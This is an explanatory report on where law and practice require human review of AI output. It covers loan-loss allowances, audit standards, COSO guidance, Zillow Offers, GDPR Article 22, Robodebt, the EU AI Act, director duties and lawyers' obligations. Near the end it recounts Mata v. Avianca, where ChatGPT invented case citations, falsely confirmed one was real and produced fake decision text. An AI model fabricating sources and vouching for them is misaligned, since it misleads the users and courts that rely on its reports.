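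Under section 906, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. For a wilful violation, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. Because the crime depends on what the officer knew, Brackwell's chief executive would not commit it by signing in good faith, even if the allowance later proved too low. The chief executive could commit it by signing after the controller had reported that the model misread farm loans, without having anyone correct the figure.

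No officer can check every estimate, so many companies ask lower-level managers to sign their own certificates first. These help the chief executive only if the managers have done the work. If the credit risk manager signs relying on an AI memo that nobody has checked, the certificates above it rely on that unchecked memo too. A company cannot report its internal control as effective if it has even one material weakness, so a poor review of a single large estimate can lead management to tell investors that internal control is ineffective.

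### How the auditor tests the estimate

The auditor must also examine the allowance itself. The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the standard on auditing estimates, offers three approaches, which auditors can combine.

Auditors can test the company's own process, including its method, data and significant assumptions. They can also develop their own estimate and compare it with the company's, or look at what happened after the end of the quarter. If a borrower goes bankrupt in January, for example, its finances were probably already poor in December. Later events are less useful for Brackwell's allowance than for many estimates, since some of the losses will not occur for years.

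When auditors test the process, they need evidence that the data are accurate and complete, or that the company has working controls to make them so. They also check whether the company has changed its data source. Significant assumptions include those where a small change has a large effect on the result, such as the default rate, and those that managers could easily bias, such as the construction overlay. Auditors consider these assumptions both separately and together, because several slightly optimistic assumptions can produce a very optimistic allowance.

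A machine-learning model makes this harder because no one at the bank chose the 6% default rate. The model calculated it from thousands of past loans and perhaps dozens of variables. The bank still made choices that the auditor can question, such as which years of loans to train the model on and which unemployment forecast to use. If nobody at the bank can identify those choices, the auditor has little to test. *AS 2501* binds auditors, not companies, but a company that ignores it is likely to have a difficult audit.

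The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) includes allowances for credit losses among its examples of estimates. In inspections of firms that audit smaller companies, PCAOB staff often found that auditors had not identified the significant assumptions, or had only asked questions and redone the arithmetic. Redoing Brackwell's arithmetic would confirm that half of 6% of $600 million is $18 million, even if the 6% was wrong. The staff also warned that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. A controller who reads the AI's estimate before forming an expectation runs the same risk.

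### The UK board declaration

If Brackwell's shares were listed in London, its whole board would have to make a public statement about its controls. Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. The board must describe how it monitored and reviewed the company's risk management and internal controls, declare whether the material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not, along with what it is doing about them. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* says that reporting under the provision begins in 2027. (The FRC, or Financial Reporting Council, is responsible for the code and for UK auditing standards.)

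The declaration is broader than section 404 because it covers operational and compliance controls as well as those over financial reporting. It could cover a check on whether an AI system approves loans lawfully, even if a failure would barely affect the accounts. But the code works by "comply or explain", as the accounting firm PwC notes, so a company may depart from the provision if it gives its reasons.

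The code does not define a material control. According to the consultancy Ankura's guide, *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*, the FRC suggests considering controls over risks to the company's solvency or business model, reports that investors rely on, fraud and critical technology. Brackwell's review of its loan allowance would probably qualify. The declaration concerns a single date, so a board could discover in March that a model was misreading farm loans, fix it by June and still declare the control effective in December. However, the FRC expects boards to report on problems that became public during the year.

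The outside check is much weaker than in the US. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) explains that the auditor's opinion does not cover the declaration and that the auditor does not have to test the controls behind it. The auditor only reads the declaration and considers whether it materially contradicts the accounts or what the auditor learned during the audit. The FRC says it has not extended the auditing requirements in response to the code. But Ankura points to a revised standard under which auditors of companies that apply the code must explain how the company's internal controls affected the audit.

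Much therefore depends on how candid boards are, and their past reporting has often lacked detail. *Provision 29*, a guide by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, cites a November 2025 FRC review which found that only 40% of companies gave meaningful detail about what their review of controls covered or who carried it out. Boards may also have a legal reason to say little. Large UK organisations can now commit an offence by failing to prevent fraud, but can defend themselves by showing that they had reasonable procedures in place. Ankura argues that this would be difficult if the board had declared a relevant control ineffective.

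### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Provision 29 sets out how a company should check AI output. COSO's guidance, which Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* dates to 23 February 2026, is more specific. It applies COSO's 2013 internal-control framework to eight types of AI use, from extracting data to forecasting. The guidance is formally about generative AI, which includes the tool that drafted the bank's memo, but COSO says the principles often apply to other kinds of AI too, and they fit the loan model well.

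The model's allowance for farming implies that farmers will default on 4% of the money lent to them. COSO treats AI outputs as claims that need evidence, so the bank would check this figure against the farmers' repayment records before accepting it, and would check more thoroughly because the amount is material. COSO also advises companies to ask first whether they need generative AI, since simpler software is sometimes more reliable.

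How much evidence a company needs depends partly on whether it relies on the AI. COSO says a company relies on AI when management depends on its output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. In COSO's example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting based only on the AI's result. The company then needs to record the prompt, settings and model version, a clear reason for the sample it checked, and how it resolved exceptions. If the AI only suggests matches and a person repeats the matching for all items or a sample, COSO calls this non-reliance and accepts lighter evidence.

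Counting sample checks as non-reliance on the AI seems too generous. Suppose someone at Brackwell repeats 60 of the month's 8,000 matches and finds no mistakes. Even if that person never misses an error, a clean sample of 60 is consistent with an error rate of nearly 5%, or almost 400 wrong entries. Brackwell still depends on the AI for the 7,940 entries that nobody checked. It would be safer to apply the stricter requirements unless a person repeats all the work.

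COSO lists five ways to validate AI outputs. The table applies them to the bank's allowance and adds a weakness of each.

| Method | Use at Brackwell's bank | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person recalculates the allowance or checks a sample of loans | Errors outside the sample |
| Performance testing | The bank runs the model on old loans whose outcomes it knows | A downturn unlike any in the old data |
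| Comparison of several models | The bank compares the result with a second AI model or a simple formula | Faults that both share, such as loans missing from the input file |
| Continuous monitoring | Software flags sudden changes or a slow drift in the results | Errors that were there from the start |
| Outside validation | An independent specialist examines the model | Changes after the specialist's visit |

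COSO lets each company choose based on the risk, the complexity of the system and its other controls. The missed accrual described earlier also contributed to an adjustment in the following month's accounts. Besides the controller's review at each close, the accounting team added alerts for changes in billing patterns and variance limits above which a person must investigate immediately. Brackwell's bank could use a similar alert for a sudden fall in the number of loans that reach the model.

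COSO also suggests that companies may need to rethink what counts as a failed control, because generative AI will always make some mistakes. It proposes setting tolerances for measures such as accuracy, bias and data leakage. This is compatible with *AS 2201*, under which a control can be effective without working perfectly. But a tolerance expressed as a percentage of items can be misleading, because a model that is right about 99% of loans could still produce a material error if the other 1% are the largest.

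Keeping the original output matters more with AI than with ordinary software, because the auditor may not be able to reproduce it. The supplier may have replaced the model by the time of the audit, and even an unchanged generative tool might not write the same memo twice. COSO recommends that companies using AI in areas of significant impact keep enough information for an audit or investigation, such as prompts, outputs and the model version.

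### Zillow Offers

In the best-documented case of algorithmic prices leading to a large accounting loss, people could change the prices and allegedly raised them. Zillow, which runs property websites in the US, began buying houses directly from their owners in 2018, under the name Zillow Offers, and renovated and resold them. It promoted its pricing technology as an advantage. According to *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, the chief executive, Rich Barton, attributed the company's progress in May 2020 to "the machines getting smarter".

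When a company buys a house to resell, it records the house as inventory at what it cost. If it later expects to receive less than that after selling costs, it must write the value down and report a loss. Even if an algorithm set the wrong purchase price, the original entry is correct and matches the purchase contract. A reviewer would find the mistake only by comparing the cost with a realistic selling price.

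Suppose the algorithm values a house at $400,000 and Zillow pays 7% more, or $428,000. If Zillow then expects to receive only $400,000 after selling costs, it has to write the house down by $28,000, ignoring renovation costs. Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow owned 9,800 houses, had contracts to buy another 8,200 and expected to lose 5% to 7% across them. The article put the write-down at $540 million in the third quarter alone.

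That last figure seems to combine two quarters. Bisnow, a property news site, reported a write-down of about $304 million in the third quarter and expected losses of another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, for a total of $544 million to $569 million. The upper end matches the figure in later court papers. RISMedia (2021), citing Zillow's own announcement, put the total at around $550 million.

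A loss of this size could also have affected Zillow's borrowing. Zillow said in its annual report for 2021 that it had pledged most of the houses as security for loans, and that some lenders could demand early repayment depending on how they valued the security.

Most of what is known about human control over the prices comes from a shareholder lawsuit, and Zillow has not been found liable. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises the complaint in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024). At first, Zillow based its offers on an algorithm and input from specialist pricing analysts. It fell behind competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy houses faster. Purchasing managers then added systematic overlays that raised the algorithm's prices by up to 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, and Zillow publicly attributed this to better pricing models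 and strong demand.

The accounts of what went wrong do not fully agree. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports an allegation that Zillow missed its buying targets in June 2021 because its algorithms underestimated how fast prices were rising. Fortune (2022) reported that the algorithm was performing poorly by the spring and that, according to analysts, Zillow overpaid because it believed its own inflated numbers. Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices. The complaint also describes a renovation backlog that left Zillow holding houses for longer. The algorithm could have priced houses too low early in the year and too high once the market slowed, with the overlays making the later error worse. The expected loss of 5% to 7% is close to the size of the largest overlays, but that alone does not show that the overlays caused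 it.

The court's summary does not explain who could reject a purchase, whether analysts could lower a price once the overlays were in place, or who approved the overlays, all of which are important for judging Zillow's controls. According to the allegations, the managers were effectively changing the pricing model for thousands of houses while the company was pressing them to buy more. A person checking one house at a time could have followed the new rule correctly and still overpaid.

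The write-down may mean that the valuation check worked after the purchasing process had failed, so it does not by itself show that Zillow's accounts were wrong. The lawsuit concerns what Zillow told investors and remains unresolved in the available records. The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026) shows that the company asked the justices in June 2026 to review an appeals court decision. Real Estate News (2026) explains that the petition is about whether the shareholders may sue as a group, not whether their allegations are true.

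## Decisions that may not be left to AI alone

Brackwell needs people to approve its loan allowance because the officers who certify the accounts, and the auditor who examines them, want evidence that someone competent has checked it. But no law forbids a machine to calculate the allowance or post the entry. Where the law does insist on a person, it usually does so in one of three ways:

| Kind of rule | Effect | Example |
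|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A company may not let a machine take the decision alone unless an exception applies | An automatic loan refusal under EU data protection law |
| Condition | A company may automate the decision if it offers safeguards, such as notice and human review | The same refusal under UK data protection law |
| Reserved act | Only a particular person or body can take the decision | A dividend, which the board of a Delaware company must declare |

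Many material corporate decisions fall under none of these. Posting a journal entry, even a large one, is an obvious example. Listed US companies must have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". Brackwell's managers can therefore authorise a class of entries in advance and let software post them. The same goes for most purchases, payments and supplier contracts, for which the company's own delegation of authority determines who must approve.

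Refusing a farmer $2,000 of credit can trigger more rules about human involvement than writing off $6 million, because the prohibitions and conditions on AI decisions come mostly from privacy and consumer law, which protects individuals. Accounting law protects investors by requiring controls that work, whether people or software operate them.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known prohibition is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

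A company may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

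The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

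The judges split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. For the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. They concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

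The judges were worried that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The judges also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", so a company can break it even if no customer objects.

The ruling did not outlaw credit scores, because SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

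Adding a person at the end of the process might not take a company's decision outside Article 22. Suppose Brackwell's bank has a branch in Dublin that lends to farmers who trade under their own names and therefore count as individuals. The branch buys scores from an agency, and a loan officer signs every refusal. If the officer refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that rate alone doesn't settle whether the bank draws strongly on the score. The Court of Justice set no percentage, and the low scorers may really be poor risks. Better evidence would be whether the officer reads anything besides the score, and whether a farmer with a low score but healthy accounts ever gets a loan.

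The ruling concerned an outside agency. When a bank scores its own applicants, the question is whether the officer has a real part in the decision. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Dublin branch can therefore comply by having an officer properly decide each case, or by automating refusals under an exception and offering human review to anyone who asks. Suppose it refuses 300 farmers a year and 15 of the refusals are wrong. At 20 minutes each, deciding every case takes an officer 100 hours and gives all 15 farmers a chance of having the mistake corrected. Under the second method, if one farmer in ten asks for a review, officers handle 30 cases. If the wrongly refused farmers ask no more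 often than the others, only one or two of the 15 reach a reviewer. They might ask more often, because they know their own finances, but most would have to ask before the two methods corrected a similar number of errors.

### The EU's plans to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased AI model could deny someone a loan, or charge them more for insurance because of their predicted health, without their knowledge or consent (Euronews, 2025).

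The member states have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (April 2026) describes a compromise text that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions. The text would clarify when automation is "necessary" for a contract, so that a company would not have to show that only a machine could take the decision. This would make the exception much easier to use, especially for lenders. A person could nearly always decide on a loan, so on a strict reading automation would almost never be necessary.

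None of this is law, and the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply until the member states and the European Parliament agree. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament's members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and it still had no position on 25 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the final talks can begin only when Parliament has a position.

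### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A company may now take most significant decisions about people by machine alone, without fitting them into one of three exceptions. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions largely survive for decisions that use sensitive data, so an insurer that sets premiums from health records has less freedom than a lender that looks only at bank statements.

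Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act sets no minimum for how long a reviewer must spend or how often they must disagree with the machine, but companies must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. If an officer at Brackwell's London branch sees a red or green light and clicks "confirm", the involvement is hard to call meaningful. It probably is meaningful if the officer reads the farmer's accounts, asks about a bad year and can lend despite a red light.

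The SCHUFA ruling does not bind UK courts, because the Court of Justice gave it after Brexit, but they may take it into account. The reference to profiling suggests a similar approach. The consequences are less serious in the UK than in the EU, however. If a court finds that the London officer's involvement was not meaningful, the London branch has broken the law only if it also failed to offer the safeguards. The Dublin branch would have broken EU law by taking the decision, unless it had an exception.

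### California and Colorado

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, although lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Some states have begun to regulate automated decisions.

California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology, and companies already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, these are decisions that result in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contracting opportunities, compensation, or healthcare services; the list does not include insurance pricing.

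The duties apply only when the company makes the decision without human involvement, so the definition of involvement does most of the work. It has three parts, which Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes from the regulations. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

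A loan officer who always follows the score could fail the analysis part of the definition even if they meet the authority part. An officer who reads the whole file and agrees with the score every time could meet all three parts, because California sets no minimum rate of disagreement. A company that wants to rely on the definition would be wise to record what its reviewers looked at.

An earlier draft of California's rule also covered technology that substantially helped a person to decide, which would have caught many of the lenders in the SCHUFA situation. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition in May 2025, after what Faegre Drinker calls broad criticism. In its written response to comments, the agency defends the final version as aimed at a higher-risk use of the technology, where no human is involved. A lender can thus avoid the duties by adding a competent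 reviewer. This could be a good result if the reviewer is effective, but otherwise customers lose the notice and the right to opt out and gain very little in return.

A company that automates a decision must give notice before it uses the technology, explain the decision on request and let people opt out. It generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer must consider what the consumer submits, understand the technology's output and have the authority to change the decision. The company must confirm receipt of an appeal within 10 business days.

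The rules apply to fewer loans than their wording suggests, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that lenders handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act covers financial products for personal, family or household use, so the rules mostly don't apply to an ordinary car loan or mortgage. They do seem to apply when a Californian farmer borrows from Brackwell's bank to buy a tractor for work.

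Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that legislators had postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 and that, after a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he would not enforce it over the summer. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

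Colorado's old AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care and assess the impact of their systems every year. The new one drops both duties but keeps disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, from the law firm Constangy, also lists human review among the law's main elements. *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, says the law covers decisions that include lending and insurance.

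Colorado's law is narrower than the one it replaced, but it still applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. It may therefore cover a decision by a loan officer in Denver who studies the file carefully but gives the score a lot of weight. In Sacramento, the same officer's review would probably take the decision outside California's rules. A lender that operates in both states would find it simpler to give notice and offer human review to everyone.

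### Robodebt

A right to respond or appeal protects people only if they can use it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the standard cautionary example, though it used a simple automated rule, not AI. The government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid.

Australian welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held their annual total. When the two did not match, a government officer used to investigate and could ask the recipient or an employer for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, the government largely removed that investigation. It sent automated letters asking people to explain the difference online, sometimes years later. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly across the year and used that to calculate a debt.

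The arithmetic fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, reporting that she earns nothing. The software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It therefore calculates that she had A$13,000 of unreported income while on benefits and generates a demand for repayment, although her reports and the tax office's total are both correct.

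The department had handled about 20,000 cases a year with the old method, and the new one produced about that many a week. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts, and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

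The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Welfare law did not allow the department to establish a debt from averaged income alone, and government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. The commission found that officials and ministers had failed to act on such warnings. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. Its 57 recommendations included a law on automated government decisions that would give people a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and would let independent experts examine the rules in the software.

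If officers had still been checking cases, they would have caught many of the false debts, because a payslip shows that income was uneven. Their checks would not have been enough if the department had told them to apply the averaging rule, and staff had sometimes averaged income even before Robodebt. Someone also had to ask whether the rule was lawful. That is a question for the people who approve a use of AI, and it cannot be settled case by case.

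The scheme also shifted the work of finding errors to the people least able to do it. If Brackwell automated its refusals, a farmer wrongly refused at its Dublin branch would be in a similar position, though the farmer would know about the refusal and could try another lender.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, regulates both the systems and the decisions they produce. The uses it classifies as high-risk include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car insurance, home insurance and loans to companies are not on the list. At Brackwell's Dublin branch, a model that scores individual farmers would be high-risk, unlike one that scores only haulage companies.

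Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. For the farm-loan model, this means that the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the model can and cannot do, for instance that it has little data on farmers who repay once a year
- watch for their own tendency to accept its scores too readily, which is known as automation bias
- interpret a score correctly
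- disregard or reverse a score in a particular case, or decide not to use the model
- interrupt the model and stop it safely.

The bank, as the user of the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. If it builds the model itself, it also has the supplier's duties.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan or premium. A human-on-the-loop arrangement might be enough if it suits the risk. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. A bank must comply with both Article 14 and Article 22 of the GDPR, and it could satisfy the first but violate the second if its refusals took effect without a person reviewing them. Article 14's effectiveness also depends on how well overseers notice mistakes, which a later section examines.

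These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for credit, insurance and other stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only after a significant change in their design. Brackwell's bank could therefore put its farm-loan model into service before that date and avoid these duties until it redesigned the model.

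The amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, though both come from the Commission's November 2025 package. The delay to the AI safeguards, one of the things Finance Watch feared, has therefore happened, but the prohibition on automated refusals still stands.

### Acts reserved to directors

Company law rarely mentions AI, but it reserves some decisions for bodies that only people can join. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person. Germany requires the same of management board members, and every UK company must have at least one human director. An AI system can't cast a director's vote in Delaware or Germany, whatever the company's delegation of authority says.

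Suppose Brackwell is a Delaware company. Its board must take these steps:

| Decision | What the law reserves |
|---|---|
| Dividend | The directors declare it, and only out of funds the law makes available |
| Merger | The board approves the agreement and declares it advisable, normally before the shareholders vote |
| Sale of all or nearly all the assets | The board approves the terms, and the shareholders then vote |
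| Choice of auditor | Under federal rules for listed companies, a committee of independent directors is responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the audit firm |

The board can delegate some matters to a committee of directors, but not the approval of a merger. In the UK, the board must approve the annual accounts and a director must sign them.

The law reserves these decisions for the board, but an AI system may calculate how much Brackwell can afford to distribute, compare merger offers and draft the board's resolution. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers, employees, or any other person with suitable expertise whom the company selected with reasonable care. An AI system is not a person, so directors are probably safer if an officer or adviser has checked its analysis and presents it as their own.

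If Brackwell's AI overstates the funds available and the board negligently declares an unlawful dividend of $30 million, the directors may have to repay it themselves. They remain liable for six years. A director who dissents can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes.

A formal vote does not prove that the board exercised judgment. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a meeting of about two hours. They had heard a 20-minute oral presentation and had not read the agreement. The court found that they had not informed themselves adequately, though it did not object to their reliance on others as such. Delaware has since let companies protect directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. The case still suggests that a court might fault a board that approved a merger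 after reading only an AI summary.

Large write-downs fall outside these reserved acts. If Brackwell decides outside its normal reporting cycle that it needs to record a material loss in the value of an asset, it must tell investors within four business days. That period starts when the board, one of its committees or an authorised officer concludes that the loss must be recorded. The rule is thus written for human decisions, but an officer can make one without a board vote. The directors usually see the figure when they review the annual report, which a majority of them must sign.

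### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

A company that builds its tools on someone else's model also has to follow the supplier's terms. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The areas include financial activities and credit, insurance, and legal matters. The policies also forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. (Lawyers have further duties of their own, which the next section covers.)

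Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classes legal guidance, insurance underwriting and claims, and financial decisions such as loan approvals as high-risk uses. When the output goes to consumers, a qualified professional in the field must review it before the company using the AI finalises it or passes it on, and the company must disclose that it used AI. These requirements do not apply to dealings between businesses.

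These terms can be stricter than the law for consumer loans. The UK allows Brackwell's London branch to automate refusals and review them afterwards. If the branch used Anthropic's model to decide on loans to the public, a qualified person would have to review each decision first. The terms require much less for internal accounting. Anthropic's requirements would not cover a journal entry that no consumer sees. OpenAI's might cover a large write-down, since "financial activities" is a broad phrase, but a routine $2,000 entry is not a high-stakes decision.

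The terms are contracts, so Brackwell could lose access to the model if it breached them, and a refused borrower would normally have no claim under them. The suppliers can change the terms at short notice and may struggle to tell from outside whether anyone really reviewed a decision.

### Five decisions compared

In the table, "nothing specific" means that the rules in that column do not require a person, though Brackwell's own controls may. The California and Colorado duties start on 1 January 2027, and those in the EU AI Act start on 2 December 2027.

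| Decision | EU | UK | California and Colorado | Company and securities law | Suppliers' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan to an individual | No refusal by machine alone without an exception. Under the AI Act, trained overseers who can override the system | Automation allowed, with notice and human review on request | California: notice, and an opt-out or human appeal, unless a person is properly involved; most household loans exempt. Colorado: notice and human review if AI materially influences the refusal | Nothing specific | OpenAI: human review. Anthropic: prior review by a qualified professional, and disclosure, if consumers see the output |
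| Pricing an individual's life or health insurance | As for the loan, if the price affects the person significantly. Stricter if it uses health data | As for the loan. Stricter if it uses health data | California: nothing specific. Colorado: as for the loan | Nothing specific | As for the loan |
| Declaring a dividend | Nothing specific in the GDPR or the AI Act | Nothing specific in data protection law | Nothing specific | Delaware: a vote of the directors | OpenAI: human review, which the directors' vote should provide. Anthropic: nothing specific |
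| Recording a large write-down | Nothing specific in the GDPR or the AI Act | Board approval of the annual accounts that contain it | Nothing specific | US: no separate board vote, but officers certify the accounts and most directors sign the annual report | OpenAI: probably human review. Anthropic: nothing specific |
| Posting a routine $2,000 entry | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | US: working controls, but managers may authorise such entries in advance | Probably nothing specific |

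## Human review of AI-assisted legal work

Lawyers who use AI have duties beyond their supplier's terms, because their professional rules make particular people responsible for particular decisions. If Brackwell's lawyers use AI to help defend the $30 million claim over faulty equipment, one lawyer has to vouch for each document filed with the court, a senior lawyer is responsible for supervising the work, and only Brackwell can decide to settle.

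### The signer, the supervisor and the client

At least one lawyer must sign every pleading and motion in a US federal civil case, or the party must if they have no lawyer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever presents the document certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to. Presenting includes relying on the document later, so a lawyer who keeps defending a brief after learning that it cites a fake case can break the rule again. Judges may punish a violation only as much as needed to deter others from repeating it, and the lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility.

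Supervisors' duties come from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) writes and the states adopt with changes. Rule 5.1 requires the lawyers who manage a firm to make reasonable efforts to see that its lawyers follow the rules. A supervisor is also responsible for another lawyer's violation if the supervisor ordered or approved it, or found out in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for work by nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors.

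In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA applied these rules to generative AI. Managers should set clear policies on its use, and supervisors should train their staff to follow them. Lawyers should not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to review every contract if they have already tested the tool by comparing its summaries with a smaller set.

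Williams (2026) objects in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers mostly lack the evidence to make this judgment. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily a reviewer would notice them. New York's courts adopted a model rule in March 2026 under which signing an AI-assisted filing attests that the signer has carefully reviewed it, but the rule does not specify how to review it. Williams's objection is strongest for a small firm with varied work. A company with thousands of similar contracts can test a tool on its own documents, as the ABA suggests.

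Under Model Rule 1.2, the client decides whether to settle, and a company acts through the people it has authorised. Suppose the customer offers to drop its $30 million claim for $6 million. Brackwell's outside lawyers must pass the offer on and can recommend it, perhaps with an AI forecast of the likely damages. The finance committee then decides, because $6 million is above the controller's limit. Accepting would add $2 million to Brackwell's expenses, since the company has accrued only $4 million for the case.

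Brackwell could authorise its lawyers in advance to settle any claim for less than, say, $10,000 without asking each time. Under the ABA's opinion, the lawyers still should not leave the negotiating to AI alone.

### Invented citations

In Mata v. Avianca (2023), an early case, a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers researched the brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without reading the cited cases, several of which did not exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers sent text that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Citing a fake opinion violates Rule 11 because, as Castel wrote, it "is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court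 Records*).

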